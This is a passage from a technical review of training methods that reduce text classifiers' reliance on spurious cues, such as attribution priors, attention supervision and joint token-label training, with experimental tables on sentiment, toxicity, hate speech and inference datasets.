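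Their own methods also check the gradient at nearby inputs. They replace the spurious words in a review with other words from a list, compute the gradients again and penalise the largest one. One version picks the replacements at random, and another searches for ones that make the gradient as large as possible.

| Training | Accuracy averaged over groups of reviews | Accuracy on the worst group |
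|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient at the original review | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Largest gradient over random replacements | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Largest gradient found by search | 86.8% | 83.0% |

Without a penalty, BERT relied almost entirely on the planted name. The ordinary gradient penalty removed much of this reliance, but worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. Searching for large gradients worked better, but the standard deviation was still 12 points.

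### Integrated Gradients and a target for each token

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up gradients along a path instead of measuring one at the end. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from an uninformative baseline input x′, which for text can be a sequence of zero embeddings. It moves in a straight line to the real input x, and the attribution of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

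In the counterexample, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

This is an instance of completeness, the general property that the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). The one-weight-per-word model trained on four film reviews gave "lackluster performances" a 0.82 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.5. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole difference of 0.32 to "performances" and nothing to "lackluster", whose weight is zero.

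Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, turned these attributions into a prior loss. They add up the attributions of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get one attribution a_i for the token. The loss then compares it with a target t_i:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ_i (a_i − t_i)²

The developer chooses a target attribution for each word on a list. The target for any word not on the list is its current attribution, so those words add nothing to the loss. Liu and Avci used a target of 0 for identity terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", which a toxicity classifier should ignore. In a separate experiment, they used a target of 1 for toxic words.

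Their unpenalised classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic, and "I am straight" 0.085. Both sentences have the same baseline, so by completeness their total attributions differ by 0.915 − 0.085 = 0.83. Suppose for simplicity that "I" and "am" have the same attributions in both sentences and that "straight" has none. Then "gay" has an attribution of 0.83, and with a target attribution of 0, the prior loss is 0.83² = 0.69.

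Liu and Avci set λ to one million, so the penalty for this sentence would add about 690,000 to the training loss, compared with a classification loss of −log(0.085) = 2.5. Even an attribution of 0.001 would add 1. With this penalty, the average attribution of "gay" in their test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000.

After training with the prior loss, the classifier gave "I am gay" a probability of 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144, a difference of only 0.003. The probability for "I am straight" had risen from 0.085, presumably because the classifier now relied mostly on the words the two sentences share.

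### Results on toxic comments

Liu and Avci trained a small convolutional network, which recognises short word sequences, on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Annotators had labelled 9.7% of them toxic. To test whether the network relied on identity terms, Liu and Avci inserted the terms into templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "You are a moronic ___".

They compared the prior loss with two alternatives. One replaced every identity term with the same artificial token, and the other gave comments containing identity terms ten times the weight in training. They also tried training an already trained classifier for a few more rounds with the prior loss added.

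The table shows averages over five runs. AUC is the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The false-positive gap is the difference between an identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed over all identity terms, so it can exceed 1. The false-negative gap is the same sum for the rate of missed toxic texts.

| Training | F1, original comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
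|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .728 | .885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | .739 | .850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity terms replaced by one token | .607 | .930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prior loss | .752 | .952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Prior loss added afterwards | .720 | .925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The prior loss nearly closed both gaps without lowering F1 on the original comments. Replacing the terms closed the gaps completely because it made all versions of a template the same text. That complete closure implies that the templates contained only terms from the developers' list, so the test can't show what happens with an identity term that the list omits.

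Liu and Avci suggest that token replacement lowered F1 because it removed useful information, but this is very unlikely to be the whole explanation. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all comments. Unless about three quarters of all comments contained an identity term, accuracy must also have fallen on comments that the replacement left unchanged. The classifier with replaced tokens may have trained badly, in which case the comparison overstates the benefit of the prior loss.

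On real comments that mentioned identity terms, the prior loss raised F1 only from .692 to .697, and false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments. A small change is unsurprising in an in-domain test, where the identity terms still help prediction, but the evidence for a large improvement therefore comes from artificial sentences.

With only 1% or 5% of the training data, a classifier trained with a target of 1 for toxic words was clearly more accurate than one trained without the prior loss. The advantage shrank as the data increased, because classifiers also learned the toxic words through ordinary training. Liu and Avci compared both classifiers with a simple rule that labelled a comment toxic if it contained any word on the list. When data were scarcest, the rule did better than either classifier.

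A target of 1 is also hard to reach. Completeness limits the sum of all attributions in a text to at most 1, so two toxic words cannot both reach the target unless other words have negative attributions. With 5% of the data, the average attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462, still below the target.

### The cost of second derivatives

The prior loss increased training time from 1 minute to 30. Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 steps, each of which needs a gradient. Using 10 steps reduced the time to 6 minutes.

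The number of steps accounts for only part of the computation. An attribution based on gradients already contains ∂F/∂x, so training to reduce the loss requires the second derivative ∂²F/∂θ∂x, which measures how ∂F/∂x changes with each network weight θ. Computing it takes extra passes through the network and more memory.

Erion and colleagues reduced the number of steps with a method called expected gradients. Instead of one fixed baseline, it uses the training examples themselves as baselines and averages over them:

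EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Here E is the average over random training examples x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. One random draw per example is enough during training, because errors average out over many updates. Each update then needs only one additional gradient, though it still involves second derivatives.

Erion and colleagues also introduced the general idea of an attribution prior, which is any differentiable penalty on attributions and needs no target for individual inputs. Their penalties encouraged neighbouring pixels or related genes to have similar attributions, or concentrated the attributions on a few inputs. They tested these penalties on images, gene activity and health records, so the results provide little evidence about text.

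Contextual decomposition avoids second derivatives altogether. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, split the network's class scores g(x) into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the contribution of a chosen token or group of tokens, and γ is everything else. Each layer processes the two parts so that they still add up to its normal output. This is easy for multiplication by weights, which can be applied to each part separately. Other operations need a rule for dividing their output between β and γ. For each marked group S in each text i, the prior loss compares its contribution with a target:

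prior loss = Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i,S) − target_i,S|

The network computes β in its forward pass, so ordinary training methods can reduce this loss. The loss can also penalise the attribution to a whole phrase, whereas the methods above penalise each token's attribution separately.

Rieger and colleagues tested it on SST film reviews with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. They planted a different cue in each of three training sets and broke the cue's link with the label in the test data.

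| Cue (positive / negative) | Share of training sentences with the cue | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| One article in each class, "a" or "the" | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" / "he" | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row gives accuracy only on test sentences with a pronoun. The penalty clearly reduced reliance on all three cues, but these figures don't show how much remained, because there is no result for a network trained without planted cues. Rieger and colleagues also didn't try the obvious alternative of deleting the cue words.

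Rieger and colleagues reported that expected gradients was too slow and needed too much memory for one of their image experiments. Erion and colleagues replied that the slowness came from errors in the reimplementation, and that their method often trains faster than contextual decomposition. In Rieger and colleagues' own timings on the digits with grey squares, a pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with contextual decomposition, 17.8 with expected gradients and 4.7 without a penalty. Contextual decomposition has a clearer advantage when a developer fine-tunes only the last few layers, because training can then skip the gradients of the earlier ones.

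### Penalising a word's effect outside its context

A hate-speech classifier should not treat "Muslim" as evidence of hate, but it may need the word to recognise an attack on Muslims. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to penalise the first use while allowing the second.

Their guided attribution, Sampling and Occlusion, measures what a word contributes on average across different contexts. A language model repeatedly rewrites the words around it. For each version, the method computes the hate score s, which is the difference between the raw scores for "hate" and "not hate", and then computes it again with the word w blanked out:

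φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)]

The prior loss is the sum of φ(w)² over all group identifiers in the text. In training, the language model made five versions of each text, with a context window of five words.

Suppose classifier A adds 3 to the hate score whenever "Muslim" occurs, while classifier B adds 3 only if an insult is next to it. In a post with an insult next to "Muslim", blanking out "Muslim" lowers either classifier's score by 3, so a penalty based on this post alone would be 3² = 9 for both. If only one in twenty rewritten contexts contains an insult, the average contribution is still 3 for A but only 0.15 for B, whose penalty falls to 0.02. Training can therefore remove A's rule and keep B's.

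Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and penalised attributions to 25 group identifiers. They tested out of domain on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these words, which they assumed were not hateful. They compared their method with removing the identifiers and with simple occlusion, which blanks out the word without rewriting its context. The table shows averages over ten runs.

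| Training | Precision, Gab | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | Articles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identifiers removed | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Simple occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Sampling and Occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Sampling and Occlusion, λ = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

With λ = 1, the penalty prevented about as many false alarms on news articles as removing the identifiers did, but the classifier found 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% when the identifiers were removed. This is good evidence that identifiers carry useful information in context. The case for rewriting the context is weaker. Simple occlusion should have lowered recall if it suppressed legitimate uses of identifiers, but recall was just as high as with rewriting, and precision was lower.

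The penalty reliably reduced false alarms about harmless texts, but it did not always improve hate detection on a new source. Kennedy and colleagues also used sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. When they trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, F1 fell from 42.8 for ordinary BERT to 39.2 with λ = 1. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, it rose from 53.8 to 56.8.

Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, a much smaller increase than with Liu and Avci's method. Sampling and Occlusion compares outputs instead of using gradients, so it needs no second derivatives.

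In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared several attribution methods for penalising reliance on words for race, gender and religion, using two newer collections of comments. Integrated Gradients needed so much computation that they tried it only for race with BERT. The penalties consistently narrowed the differences between groups in how often the classifier missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy, but did not improve every measure of fairness. Attention and gradient times input offered the best balance between fairness and accuracy.

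An earlier study that tuned the penalty for accuracy reported that suppressing sensitive features could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing λ by a score that combined accuracy and fairness. Their explanation supports Ross and colleagues' warning about validation data. A developer who can test for the cue separately should use that test to set λ.

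### Where the penalty fails

All of these penalties need a list of tokens, so they can't directly target cues such as hypothesis length or shared words. Penalising phrases doesn't solve this, since someone still has to specify the phrases.

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to search for unknown cues. They train a classifier, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train another classifier to avoid them. Repeating this produces several classifiers that use different evidence, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second classifier already avoided the cue. On messages from an atheism newsgroup and a Christianity newsgroup, accuracy on new messages fluctuated from one classifier to the next.

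Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, automated the choice of tokens within a single training run. Their method flags the quarter of tokens with the highest attributions in each text and penalises the squares of those attributions. This rule does not distinguish a spurious cue from a word like "tedious", which should also have a high attribution. The method is therefore closer to a general penalty on strong reliance than to a prior about particular words.

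Their results are correspondingly modest. They trained RoBERTa on three sources of sentiment data and tested it on a fourth. When the fourth source was tweets, F1 differed by 0.244 between the old and new data, compared with 0.261 when the method flagged random tokens and 0.238 for the best rival method. The standard deviations were around 0.02.

Even a complete list causes problems if a listed word sometimes matters to the correct label. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity term even where someone uses it as an insult. After training, the embedding of "gay" was closest to that of the padding token, which fills the empty space after short texts, so the classifier had learned to treat the word almost as a blank. Sampling and Occlusion reduces this problem only if the language model rarely generates hateful contexts. Otherwise, the penalty also discourages the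 classifier from using the word where it matters.

Suppressing the listed words can also make a classifier rely more on other words. Ghitu and colleagues note this risk when a dataset contains several spurious cues. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, the twenty words with the highest average attributions after training included "poisoned" and "rotting", which are plausible signs of dehumanising language, but also "ought" and "stayed", which had risen by 5,606 places. Low attributions on the listed words are weak evidence of success, because a network can sometimes reduce the loss without changing its decisions.

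## Supervising attention with token labels

Training on gradient attributions is slow because the loss needs second derivatives. Attention weights can be trained without them because the network computes the weights in its forward pass. Attention supervision trains the weights to match a reference pattern, usually a rationale. Researchers hope that a classifier trained to give "tedious" a high attention weight will rely on that word instead of "movie".

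### From highlighted words to an attention loss

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the sentence "I hate this movie", in which an annotator has highlighted "hate".

1. Take the attention that the classification token pays to each token in the text. The standard BERT has 12 layers, and each layer computes 12 separate sets of attention weights, called heads. The developer has to choose some heads or average over them. Most use the last layer, because the classifier bases its answer on the classification token's vector from that layer.
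2. Turn the rationale into weights that add up to one, as attention weights do. The simplest way is to divide the total equally among the highlighted tokens and give the others zero. Herrewijnen and colleagues instead apply the softmax function to the marks 0, 1, 0, 0, which gives 0.175, 0.475, 0.175 and 0.175.
3. Measure how far the attention is from this reference.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the classification loss.

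Five losses are common in the third step. In the table, a_i is the attention on token i, d_i is the reference and n is the number of tokens. The values are for a classifier whose attention on the four words is 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40.

| Loss | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | (1/n) Σ (a_i − d_i)² | 0.037 |
| Mean absolute error | (1/n) Σ \|a_i − d_i\| | 0.175 |
| KL divergence | Σ d_i log(d_i / a_i) | 0.27 |
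| Order loss | Positive if an unhighlighted token gets more attention than a highlighted one | Positive |
| Attention mass | (1/n) × total attention on unhighlighted tokens | 0.20 |

Joshi and colleagues used the order loss to require highlighted tokens to rank above the others. The loss is positive here because "this" and "movie" both get more attention than "hate".

The same change in attention can lower some losses and raise others. Suppose the attention shifts to 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. The attention mass loss falls to 0.04 and the order loss to zero. But the absolute error rises to 0.19, the squared error to 0.047 and the KL divergence to 0.38, because the softmax reference assigns only 0.475 to "hate". In long texts, this reference assigns even less to the highlighted tokens. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used have 489 tokens on average, 33 of them highlighted.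 For such a review, the softmax reference assigns 16% of the attention to the highlighted tokens, compared with 7% under uniform attention.

The losses also differ in size. For an untrained BERT on these reviews, the KL divergence was 0.084 and the squared error was 0.0000008, so the same λ could make one loss dominate training and leave the other with no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore scale each attention loss to the size of the classification loss before applying λ.

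A classifier can have a low attention loss and still use a cue. By the last layer, the vector for "hate" already contains information from the other words, so the classification token can attend only to "hate" and still receive information about "movie". Attention heads that the loss does not act on can also pass along information about "movie".

### Gains on inference data

Katakkar and colleagues found that highlights did little for natural language inference. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) obtained small but consistent gains by supervising attention. They fine-tuned BERT on all 550,152 training pairs in SNLI, far more than most work with rationales uses.

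The e-SNLI annotators explained each pair in two ways, by highlighting words and by writing a sentence. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the written explanation was that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Stacey and colleagues marked the words in the pair that also occurred in the written explanation, excluding function words, which left "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They turned each kind of explanation into a reference that divides attention equally among the marked tokens, then averaged the two references. If the annotator had highlighted words only in the hypothesis, they used only the written explanation, so that the classifier would learn to attend to both sentences.

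To choose the heads, they supervised each of the 12 heads in the last layer alone and ranked them by the resulting accuracy. They then tried supervising the best 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Three worked best, perhaps because heads have different roles and training them all towards one pattern interferes with some of these roles. With H supervised heads, the loss was

total loss = classification loss + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

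They chose λ = 1 for BERT by validation accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over 25 training runs. The hard part of SNLI contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool existing models.

| Test set | No supervision | Three heads supervised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI, hard part | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
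| MultiNLI, same genres as in its training data | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are too consistent to be due to chance, but the gain on HANS is not significant after correction for the number of tests. The type of explanation made little difference. On validation data, written explanations raised accuracy by 0.46 points, highlights by 0.52 and the combination by 0.57. With DeBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT, supervision raised SNLI accuracy only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

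In the unsupervised BERT, the premise and the separator after it received 23% of the classification token's attention, compared with 51% when all 12 heads were supervised. Stacey and colleagues suggest that this increase explains the larger gain on the hard part of SNLI, where the hypothesis alone is misleading. If so, attending to the premise did little to reduce reliance on artifacts in the hypothesis, since the difference in accuracy between the full SNLI test set and its hard part shrank only from 10.4 points to 10.0.

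Any additional loss can act as regularisation, so an improvement may not come from the information in the rationales. To check this, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the reference weights within each sentence. Training on the shuffled weights gave 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on the hard part, both lower than with no supervision, so the choice of which words to weight mattered in this experiment.

### Random tokens as a control

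Herrewijnen and colleagues made a similar comparison with much less training data and got a different result. They supervised the attention in the last layer of BERT and DeBERTa, averaged over its heads. The tasks were sentiment classification, hate speech detection and stance detection (deciding whether a comment supports or opposes something). They trained on 100, 200 or 500 examples and on the full datasets.

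The control replaced the highlighted tokens in each text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. This random reference therefore directs attention to words that the annotator did not consider important. If the rationales help because of their content, the random reference should be useless or harmful.

The next table shows F1 for BERT trained on 500 film reviews, averaged over three runs. Without supervision, it scored 0.74 on film reviews and 0.53 on Yelp reviews.

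| Attention loss | Film reviews, human rationales | Film reviews, random tokens | Yelp, human rationales | Yelp, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Supervising attention with random tokens gave better results than no supervision with every loss, and better results than human rationales when the loss was absolute error. Human rationales improved on no supervision by up to 18 points in-domain and 27 points on Yelp, but random tokens can also produce most of those gains. Without the random-token comparison, all of the improvement would have been attributed to the annotators.

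The unsupervised score is unreliable because its standard deviation across the three runs was 0.16, so at least one run probably went badly. The automatic search for training settings had also given this classifier the largest step size allowed, which can make training unstable. With all 1,472 training reviews, the unsupervised classifier scored 0.92 on film reviews and 0.79 on Yelp, and supervision of either kind changed these scores by at most 0.04.

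Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the gains to noise that hinders overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training reviews, so a classifier could lower its training loss only by memorising individual examples. Without supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The supervised classifiers did not overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same for human and random tokens. This is good evidence that attention losses hinder memorisation, though it doesn't prove that less memorisation caused the gains on real labels.

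The noise explanation would also account for the different result on SNLI. A classifier trained on half a million pairs needs much less protection from overfitting, so a meaningless reference only hurts its performance. With so much data, the small gains from human explanations probably do reflect their content.

### Planted punctuation

Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested how much classifiers relied on a planted cue. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in the altered positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in the altered negative ones. They then tested each classifier on reviews with the same cue, reviews with the cue flipped and unaltered reviews.

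Every version of BERT scored at least 0.99 on reviews with the planted cue. The table shows F1 on the other two test sets, again averaged over three runs.

| Supervision of BERT | Flipped cue, 25% altered | Flipped, 50% | Flipped, 75% | Unaltered reviews, 25% altered | Unaltered, 50% | Unaltered, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Squared error, human | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
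| Squared error, random | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| KL divergence, human | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| KL divergence, random | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Attention mass, human | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Attention mass, random | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Here human rationales did better than random tokens. The random selection never included exclamation or question marks, so the advantage can't come only from directing attention away from the cue. Directing attention towards words that express sentiment must also have helped.

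But the classifier still relied heavily on punctuation. The best supervised BERT scored 0.27 on the flipped reviews, where guessing would score about 0.5. With 75% of the training reviews altered, supervision had almost no effect on the flipped reviews, but it raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83. The classifier had evidently also learned to recognise sentiment from wording, which it used when the planted pattern was absent, but it still followed the punctuation when the two disagreed.

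The choice of loss mattered too. With the order loss, human rationales never did better than random tokens on flipped reviews, and did better on unaltered reviews only when 25% of the training reviews were altered (0.87 compared with 0.84).

Without supervision, DeBERTa depended less on the cue than BERT did. Its F1 on flipped reviews was 0.51, 0.16 and 0.05 for the three shares of altered reviews. With absolute error and human rationales, it was 0.73, 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.52, 0.21 and 0.20 for random tokens. The pattern is similar to BERT's but much less certain. At 25%, the standard deviations across three runs were between 0.24 and 0.34, larger than the differences between the averages. With the order loss and human rationales, DeBERTa scored 0.45 on flipped reviews at 75%, but this is not a success, because its score on unaltered reviews fell from 0.88 to 0.69. Some of the published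 DeBERTa figures also look like copying errors, since the averages for squared error are identical for human and random tokens.

With half the reviews altered, Herrewijnen and colleagues tried values of λ up to about 150, at which the attention loss starts out 150 times as large as the classification loss. Raising λ with human rationales improved scores on flipped reviews, using squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa. Random tokens did not bring the same improvement. A developer who chose λ by accuracy on data with the cue would have no reason to choose such a high value, which is the problem Ross and colleagues warned about.

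Supervising attention changed attribution scores much less than it changed attention. Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by hiding different combinations of tokens. They measured how often attention and SHAP each ranked a highlighted token above an unhighlighted one, where 0.5 is chance. With half the reviews altered, supervising BERT's attention with squared error raised this figure from 0.58 to 0.70 for attention, but only from 0.55 to 0.57 for SHAP. Either SHAP missed a real change in how the classifier decides, or most of the change in attention had no effect on its decisions.

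### Spreading attention evenly

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, use a prior that needs no token labels. It spreads attention as evenly as possible over the whole text, whereas a rationale concentrates it on a few words. They reason that a hate-speech classifier overreacts to a word like "girl" when it builds that word's vector with too little information from the context.

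They measure the spread of attention by its entropy, which is high when the weights are even. For each token i in a layer, they average the attention weights over the heads, apply a softmax to the averages and compute

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

They average H_i over all tokens in each layer, sum the averages across all 12 layers, and subtract this sum, weighted by λ, from the classification loss. Unlike the losses above, this one acts on the attention of every token in every layer.

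With four tokens, perfectly even attention has an entropy of 1.39. If one token gets all the attention, the entropy is zero without the additional softmax and 1.27 with it. The softmax therefore makes the preference for even attention quite mild unless λ is large.

Attanasio and colleagues compared their loss with the word-list penalty that Kennedy and colleagues applied to group identifiers. They fine-tuned BERT on English tweets labelled for misogyny. To measure bias, they filled templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___" with words for women. The table gives AUC in percent, computed by comparing only sentences that contain the same word.

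| Training | AUC, templates | F1, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| Word-list penalty | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| Word-list penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 51.1 |
| Even attention | 80.1 | 70.9 |

The word-list penalty depends on a complete list. After the researchers removed two of the list's 24 words, the classifier separated hateful from harmless sentences less well than ordinary BERT (third row). The even-attention loss needs no list, and it matched or exceeded ordinary BERT on both measures.

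The other two datasets provide weaker support. On Italian tweets, AUC was 47.3 for ordinary BERT and 48.6 with even attention, both slightly worse than chance. On the third dataset, F1 for the hateful class rose from 70.1 to 91.9, but 88% of the test tweets were hateful, so labelling every tweet hateful would score about 94. Template AUC on this dataset did rise, from 69.4 to 74.3.

Spreading attention evenly did not help against planted punctuation. When Herrewijnen and colleagues tried it on BERT with 25% of the reviews altered, F1 was 0.05 on flipped reviews and 0.78 on unaltered ones, compared with 0.07 and 0.89 without supervision. It probably failed because the punctuation occurred throughout each review. Spreading attention can weaken the influence of a single conspicuous word, but a cue that occurs in every sentence still receives much of the attention. Their version also acted only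 on the classification token in the last layer, so it was not a full test of the original method.

### Supervised attention for hate speech

Recent work applies attention supervision mainly to hate speech detection. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech. They supervised only the seventh head of the eighth layer, after finding that the choice among the later layers made little difference.

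A token is labeled 1, meaning part of the rationale, if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the mean squared difference between the attention weights and these labels. It applies only to offensive and hateful posts, since normal posts have no rationales. Attention weights add up to one, so the loss can reach zero only if a post has exactly one token labeled 1. If it has more, the loss is lowest when the attention is divided equally among them.

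With λ = 10, supervised BERT reached an accuracy of 69.6% and a macro F1 (the average of F1 over the classes) of 0.682, compared with published figures of 69.0% and 0.674 for ordinary BERT. The attention weights changed far more, as the next table shows for different values of λ. "Overlap" is an F1 score that counts a match when the high-attention tokens overlap with the rationale by more than half. "Precision" is the share of high-attention tokens that annotators had marked.

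| λ | Macro F1, classification | Overlap with rationales | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.265 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.397 | 0.831 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.503 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.942 |

Eilertsen and colleagues present the result as better explanations with almost no loss of accuracy. But retraining this head, one of BERT's 144, to attend to completely different words barely changed the classifier's performance, which suggests that the head has little influence on the decision. Results on 7,000 Portuguese comments were similar. With λ = 10, overlap rose from 0 to 0.716 and macro F1 rose from 0.903 to 0.910.

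The bias measures don't suggest that the classifier relied less on identity terms. One is the AUC for separating toxic from normal posts that mention the same group, averaged across groups with more weight on those with the worst scores. It was 0.717 without supervision and 0.716 with λ = 100. Two earlier methods trained on the same rationales had scored 0.807 and 0.815. Eilertsen and colleagues did not run a flipped-cue test, which would have been a more direct check.

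One of their examples shows why attention is hard to interpret. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed racial slur, the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur, and the classifier correctly labelled the post as normal. High attention on a word doesn't show whether the classifier counts it as evidence for or against hate, or uses it at all.

The reference labels for hate speech are also uncertain, because annotators disagree about which words matter. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain. They repeated the experiment with several ways of combining the annotators' highlights, training once for each.

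| Reference | Macro F1, English | Macro F1, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens marked by a majority | 0.682 | 0.906 |
| Tokens marked by anyone | 0.662 | 0.897 |
| Graded by how many annotators marked the token, KL divergence | 0.673 | 0.909 |
| Random tokens | 0.659 | 0.904 |

The version with graded references also learned from graded class labels, so its score does not isolate the effect of the rationales. Training on random tokens worked slightly worse than training on majority marks in English and about equally well in Portuguese, but it is not a clean control either. In English, attention trained on the random tokens overlapped with the human rationales at least as well as attention trained on the majority marks (0.557 compared with 0.539). This would be very unlikely if the tokens had been drawn at random from the whole post, so many of them were probably tokens that annotators had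 marked.

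## Training hidden activations to predict token labels

Developers can also use token labels to train the hidden activations, the vectors on which the classifier bases its answer. They add a second output to the network that predicts, from each token's activation, whether an annotator highlighted that token. They hope that if the activations distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones, the classifier will rely on the relevant ones.

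### Two heads on shared layers

This is joint training, with two heads on the same layers. The classification head computes the probability p of the correct class from the summary vector z, as usual. The token head uses the last hidden activation h_i of each token to compute the probability q_i that the token is highlighted:

q_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h_i + c)))

Training sets the vector v and the number c. For a text of n tokens, the combined loss is

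total loss = −log p + (λ/n) Σ_i ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is −log q_i for a highlighted token and −log(1 − q_i) for any other.

Suppose an annotator highlighted only "tedious" in "This movie is tedious", and the token head gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. Their average loss is 0.31. The gradient for each token's score is proportional to its probability q_i minus its label, which is 0.4 for "movie", −0.4 for "tedious" and 0.1 for the other two. Training therefore mainly lowers the score of "movie" and raises that of "tedious", and these corrections change all the layers the two heads share. The developer can discard the token head after training, so the classifier needs no extra computation to run.

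Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens*, developed an early version for LSTMs, in which the token probabilities also serve as attention weights:

a_i = q_i / Σ_k q_k and z = Σ_i a_i h_i

They used squared error instead of cross-entropy and weighted the text loss and the token loss equally. They also added other losses with smaller weights. Some trained the model to predict words from their neighbours, and another pushed the highest token score in each text towards the text's label and the lowest towards zero. The table shows F1 for classifying whole sentences.

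| Training | Hedged claims | Grammatical errors | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text labels only | 83.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 94.0 |
| Text and token labels | 85.9 | 85.4 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
| Text labels and word prediction | 85.7 | 85.5 | 89.7 | 94.0 |
| All losses | 87.2 | 86.0 | 91.7 | 96.1 |

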